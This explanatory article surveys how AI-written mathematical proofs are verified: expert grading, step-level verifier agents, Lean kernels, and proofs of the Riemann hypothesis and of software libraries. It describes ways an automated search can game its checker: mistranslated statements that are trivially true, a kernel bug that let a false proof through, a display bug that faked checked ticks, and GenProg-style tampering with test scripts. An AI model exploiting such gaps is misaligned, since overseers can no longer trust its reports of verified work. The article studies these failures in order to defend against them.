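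FirstProof is a set of ten research-level questions whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. They released the questions in February 2026 and the solutions about a week later. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models. Both versions answered the same six questions and returned nothing for the other four.

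Most of the experts consulted considered 9 of the 12 answers correct, including at least one for each of the six questions. For Problem 5, one version used an outdated meaning of "slice filtration" and the other used the modern one. The experts acknowledged that the question was ambiguous, so whether an answer is judged correct also depends on how the reader interprets the question.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers did not grade the first set and designed the second as a formal benchmark. The verdicts on Aletheia therefore come from experts chosen by its developers, and some of those experts are partly affiliated with Google.

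One of the three unsuccessful answers was a proof for Problem 7, which is about closed manifolds. These are finite spaces without an edge, such as the surface of a doughnut. Each has a universal cover, a space that unrolls it, as an infinite plane unrolls the doughnut's surface. The symmetries of the cover that leave the original space unchanged form the fundamental group of the original space. The problem is whether a certain kind of group can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold if the group contains a symmetry that undoes itself when applied twice, and if the manifold's universal cover has no holes that calculations with rational numbers can detect.

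The invalid proof is an argument by contradiction that no such manifold exists. It uses the Euler characteristic, which for a surface divided into cells is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. The symmetry pairs each point of the cover X with a different point, and merging each pair gives a smaller space Y. Every cell of Y corresponds to two cells of X, so the characteristic of X should be twice that of Y, and therefore even. But because X has no detectable holes, the version of the characteristic used in the proof must be 1 or −1, which are both odd.

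The doubling rule is true for spaces with finitely many cells, but X has infinitely many. Its characteristic has to be calculated by counting holes instead, and the number of holes need not double. The claim in the proof that the rule holds for a broad class of spaces with finitely many holes is false.

Aletheia's verifier accepted this proof. Deep Think then rechecked every answer before the team submitted it and rated this one "fixable", but the revised version still contained the error. The conclusion was right, since the other version of Aletheia reached it with a valid proof. A judge that settled on its own answer first and then compared only the conclusions would also have accepted the invalid proof.

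### Checking one step at a time

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested whether a more detailed check would catch such errors, using 21 AI-written proofs of FirstProof problems. Experts considered 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

Sun's agent splits a proof into small steps and writes out the reasoning behind each one. For each step, it must list what comes from earlier in the proof, what comes from outside and what is routine. For every outside theorem, it must give the exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a reason why the theorem applies. A step stays open until the agent has justified it. If the agent finds a flaw, it examines the step again before rejecting the proof. It also rejects a proof after five consecutive attempts without progress.

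Sun compared this agent with three simpler checks. All four used versions of GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check of the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Strict check of the whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| One sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Step-by-step agent | 8.0 | 10.0 |

All three simpler checks repeatedly accepted the invalid proof of Problem 7. GPT-5.4 comes from a different company than Gemini, so an outside judge would not have been enough to catch the error.

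Sun attributes the difficulty partly to the lack of counterexamples online. The false rule also closely resembles a true one, and the proof states it with technical conditions that make it look carefully qualified. A proof by contradiction is supposed to reach an impossible result, so reaching one did not reveal a mistake.

The step-by-step agent rejected all ten invalid proofs, one more than the check that read one sentence at a time. It also rejected three valid proofs, again one more, so the two methods had the same overall accuracy. Those three valid proofs relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. For example, researchers who work on Problem 7 assume that the groups are linear (roughly, that matrices can represent them), which is not true of all such groups.

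Sun also ran the agent ten times on a shortened version of the invalid proof, with the convention about linear groups stated. The agent rejected the proof nine times, but not always for a good reason. It sometimes objected that the false step contradicted something established earlier, although a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach such a contradiction.

A much simpler method did better on the same 21 proofs. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or significant gaps in each proof, instead of asking whether the proof was correct, it classified all of them correctly. Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussions of FirstProof, which is plausible, but it is still unclear how much of the agent's elaborate procedure is necessary.

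### Results that survived, and later systems

Aletheia also produced proofs that experts accepted. Its valid solution to Problem 7 answered a question that a 2023 book had listed as open, although three mathematicians had already solved it without publishing their proof. Aletheia's argument was different enough from theirs for a separate paper. Feng and colleagues report another paper, on constants called eigenweights, whose mathematical content came entirely from Aletheia. Earlier researchers could calculate these constants only in some cases. Starting from Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051, people developed a more general theorem with AI assistance.

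A much larger share of Aletheia's answers were correct on FirstProof (9 of 12) than in the Erdős run two months earlier. Better base models and changes to the agent probably helped, but the FirstProof questions also all had known answers, whereas some of the Erdős problems may be far beyond any current method.

Later systems in 2026 solved much harder problems. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, which an internal model had produced after attempting about 4,000 problems. About half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but the share needing withdrawal or revision may be higher, because nobody had graded the whole collection as mathematicians graded the Erdős answers.

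Liu also describes OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent flags possible errors and another decides whether each is real. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, it found a significant mistake that the company's internal review had missed. Liu helped develop the system, but experts independently confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all eleven preprints survived revision. This suggests that errors in the best AI-written proofs are now typically repairable, whereas most of Aletheia's Erdős answers were fundamentally wrong.

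OSVerify also misses invalid proofs. In one test on FirstProof solutions, it ran on a deliberately weak model and was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. It caught 58% of the invalid proofs, compared with 36% for a majority vote of 16 ordinary checks. Training the agent that confirms errors raised OSVerify's rate to 62%, so more than a third of the invalid proofs still passed.

### What the experts added and what it cost

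Feng and colleagues reviewed the Erdős answers and found wrong proofs that Aletheia had accepted. The hardest and most time-consuming part of their review was finding out whether a correct answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during these checks, and later to four. A machine-checked proof would not have settled either question, because it can show that a statement is true but not that it is new or the one Erdős meant.

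This review required many people. The study credits 18 of its authors with mathematical contributions, and the team also consulted outside experts. Mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields took until about 21 December to reduce the 212 answers to 27 for specialists to examine. The team doesn't report the total hours, but it reviewed about 16 answers for each one that was correct as intended, and 53 for each new result. Feng and colleagues note that claims about AI accelerating science often leave out the time spent on such checking.

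Judging even one proof can require several specialists. Three experts in symplectic geometry had approved one of Aletheia's solutions to FirstProof's Problem 8 when another mathematician expressed doubts. Feng and colleagues eventually collected seven opinions. Five reviewers considered the proof correct, two considered it incomplete, and none identified an actual error. They disagreed about whether the detail missing from a vague passage called for only the minor revisions a journal might request or left the proof unfinished.

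## Formal proof checkers as the outside verifier

A formal proof avoids disputes like the one over Aletheia's solution to Problem 8, because it spells out every step in a language with exact rules, and a program checks each step. Until recently, writing one took too much work to be routine. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. At that speed, a search can use a proof checker as its evaluator.

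### What the kernel checks

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. In overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an example theorem is named "two_eq_two" and states that 2 = 2. In place of a proof it has "sorry", a placeholder for a proof not yet written.

In Lean, a statement is a type, which specifies what would count as a proof, and a proof is an object of that type. Take the statement "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". A proof of it is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. A function that returned the proof of A twice would have the wrong type, so the kernel would reject it. Long proofs combine many such objects.

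People and language models usually write short commands, which other parts of Lean turn into a proof object. Errors in those parts should do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls the part that builds proof objects "untrusted by design".

A proof may also rely on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are, roughly, that equivalent statements are equal, that related objects can be merged into one, and that an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection. An author can add others, even the theorem to be proved, so a reviewer has to check which axioms a theorem depends on. Lean lists them on request, and any use of "sorry" appears in the list.

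If the kernel works correctly, acceptance guarantees that the formal statement, under its formal definitions, follows from the listed axioms, but not that the statement means what its name suggests. Someone could name the statement 2 = 2 "riemann_hypothesis", and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

Persuasive text has no effect because it never reaches the kernel. In a Lean file, the claim of a "critical system override" that worked on AlphaEvolve's guards would be a comment, which is not part of the proof object. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs, since the checker rejects anything invalid and makes them try again. A longer search also doesn't raise the risk of accepting an invalid proof, as it usually would with other evaluators, because a correct kernel rejects every invalid proof it checks.

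### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a statement about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

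One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof is correct. It applied four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before. The formal statement must match the intended theorem, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and no other, and the proof must not exploit a fault in the kernel.

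The kernel cannot check the first of these, but experts in Lean and number theory had done so before the proof existed. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Under this statement, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point 1, where the true function is infinite but a Lean function still needs some value. Since the statement came first, the search could not change it.

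Alpöge's own files could still have redefined a familiar name. Reviewers therefore wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proved and found an exact match.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked the axioms by scanning all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. The release proves five theorems, which cover the original hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, written independently in another language, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind them and found no errors.

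Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with its own checking, as GenProg's patches to PHP interfered with the script that tested them. To prevent this, the Lean and Mathlib communities exported the proof as data that cannot run and ran several checkers on the export. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export.

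On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. In Rubinstein's test, all six available kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. That run did not use the usual sandbox because the university's computers did not allow it, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with the sandbox on.

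These checks established within days that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they do not explain why. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, stated in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those steps.

### A false disproof of Fermat

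Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false and nobody can prove it.

Now suppose someone asks a search to prove or disprove the theorem. A disproof has to establish that

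there are natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n ≥ 3, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Without the missing condition, the statement is trivially true. A candidate can prove it with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. The search could then report a machine-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Excluding only the case where all three numbers are zero would not help, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement has to require that a and b are both positive.

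Anyone who knows Lean would notice this mistake in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family. An AI wrote the library that contains these definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the sporadic groups carefully.

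Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition covered too many groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended and the proof would still succeed.

### Translation by a language model

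The usual way to turn a written proof into a formal one is now autoformalization, in which a language model does the translation. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In the easier one, the formal statement is already known to be right, and the model only has to find a formal proof of it. That proof can depart from the written argument to any extent and still establish the theorem, although the written argument may be wrong.

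In the harder version, the model also translates the statement and its definitions into a formal language. The kernel can't check whether the translation means the same as the original. If a language model checks this instead, the search again depends on a model's judgment, and a model closely related to the translator may misread the text in the same way.

Search can make translation errors worse. Suppose 5% of a model's translations drop a condition and become trivially true. If the system makes ten attempts at a hard problem and translates it afresh each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one translation is trivial, and the system is most likely to prove that one. If it translates the problem once and reuses the result, the chance stays at 5%, and a person has only one statement to check before the search begins.

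A paper's Lean code may not check its main theorem, as OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers shows. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, and by Buzzard's count the code for around 38 of them (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The 13% is more a measure of how often a reader would be wrong to assume that the accompanying Lean code checks the main result. It is not a rate of translation errors, because OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems.

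A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Liu notes a further dispute over whether the theorem stated in Lean captures the informal one. The second dispute matters more for the theorem, because a Lean proof of the right statement would still establish it even if the argument differed from the written one.

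Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. A faithful translation requires resolving those ambiguities, and no algorithm can solve even the halting problem in every case, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. The result is about the worst case and does not show how often a current model mistranslates an ordinary theorem.

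### Informal search, formal checking

Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, give the two kinds of work to two agents. One of them, Rethlas, searches for a proof in ordinary language. One part drafts proofs and another checks them, much as in Aletheia, and both run on GPT-5.4. The drafting part tries small examples, looks for counterexamples, breaks the problem into subgoals and searches a database of about 13.6 million mathematical statements. The checking part looks for skipped steps and unused assumptions. It also checks that every cited theorem exists and uses its terms in the same sense as the new proof.

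In Aletheia, a proof that passed this stage was the final answer. In the newer system it is only a candidate, and the second agent, Archon, has to turn it into Lean code that compiles. Archon divides the proof into smaller tasks and revises its code repeatedly.

The two agents resolved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. Rethlas found the key ingredient, a technical result by Jensen, through its database. While translating the proof, Archon filled nontrivial gaps in the written argument and in the works it cited. Rethlas's own checker, a language model, had approved the argument without those details. The finished code also passed Comparator, one of the tools that reviewers later used on the Riemann proof. In separate tests, Archon formalized proofs of two other research-level results, one on its own and one after a one-sentence hint.

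This arrangement lets the search explore in ordinary language, where sketches and half-formed ideas are still useful, without relying on a language model for the final verdict. A failure at the formal stage is harder to interpret than a success, because the proof may be wrong or Archon may have been unable to translate it. After a success, as Ju and colleagues point out, a reader only has to check that the main statement and its definitions express the intended mathematics. That is usually much less reading than the whole proof.

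### Faults in the kernel and around it

All these guarantees depend on a kernel without exploitable bugs. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance and without any "sorry". The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda.

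It exploited how the kernel handled certain definitions of new types inside other types. For these, the kernel built an auxiliary type, which could leave out some expressions from the original definition before the kernel had checked them. A nonsensical expression in the right place made it possible to prove "False", a statement that should have no proof. In Lean, anything can be derived from False, including a disproof of Collatz. The part of Lean that normally prepares definitions would have caught the expression, but the code sent the definition straight to the kernel.

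Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the old version accepted it because of an unrelated bug. That bug had been reported and fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

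Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on a second checker. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. de Moura replied that the exploit had needed a separate bug in each of two programs. OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found several in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, although it comes from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a false proof that anyone had believed.

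Tools around the kernel can also make an invalid proof look checked. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found a bug in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. Exploiting it made a few lines of code appear on screen with the blue ticks that mark a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms revealed the trick. A search that used the ticks as its score would have counted the proof as a success.

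Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. This proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but not a fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in Rust. To get past both, a false proof would probably have to exploit matching faults in two unrelated compilers.

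### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proofs can also establish properties of programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.

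The team turned these tests into formal statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved a statement for each of 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. Each proof shows that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

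OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length for Rocq, another proof checker, at about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed. One bug, in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

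The proofs do not cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never reach. They apply to RISC-V machine code running in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux, so a version compiled for an ordinary laptop would need its own proof. The guarantee may not hold if the real hardware differs from the model.

The formal statement's main omission is correct output, since a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. A library that ignored its input and did nothing would satisfy the statement, just as GenProg's empty list satisfied a test for sorted output. Likewise, a proof that a patched library cannot crash does not show whether the patch removed a useful feature, which was the usual fault in GenProg's patches.

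For one program, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, Claude also proved that the code conforms to RFC 1950, the published specification of this data compression format. The proof was possible because engineers had already written down exactly what the format requires, which nobody has done for a good story or a well-argued essay.
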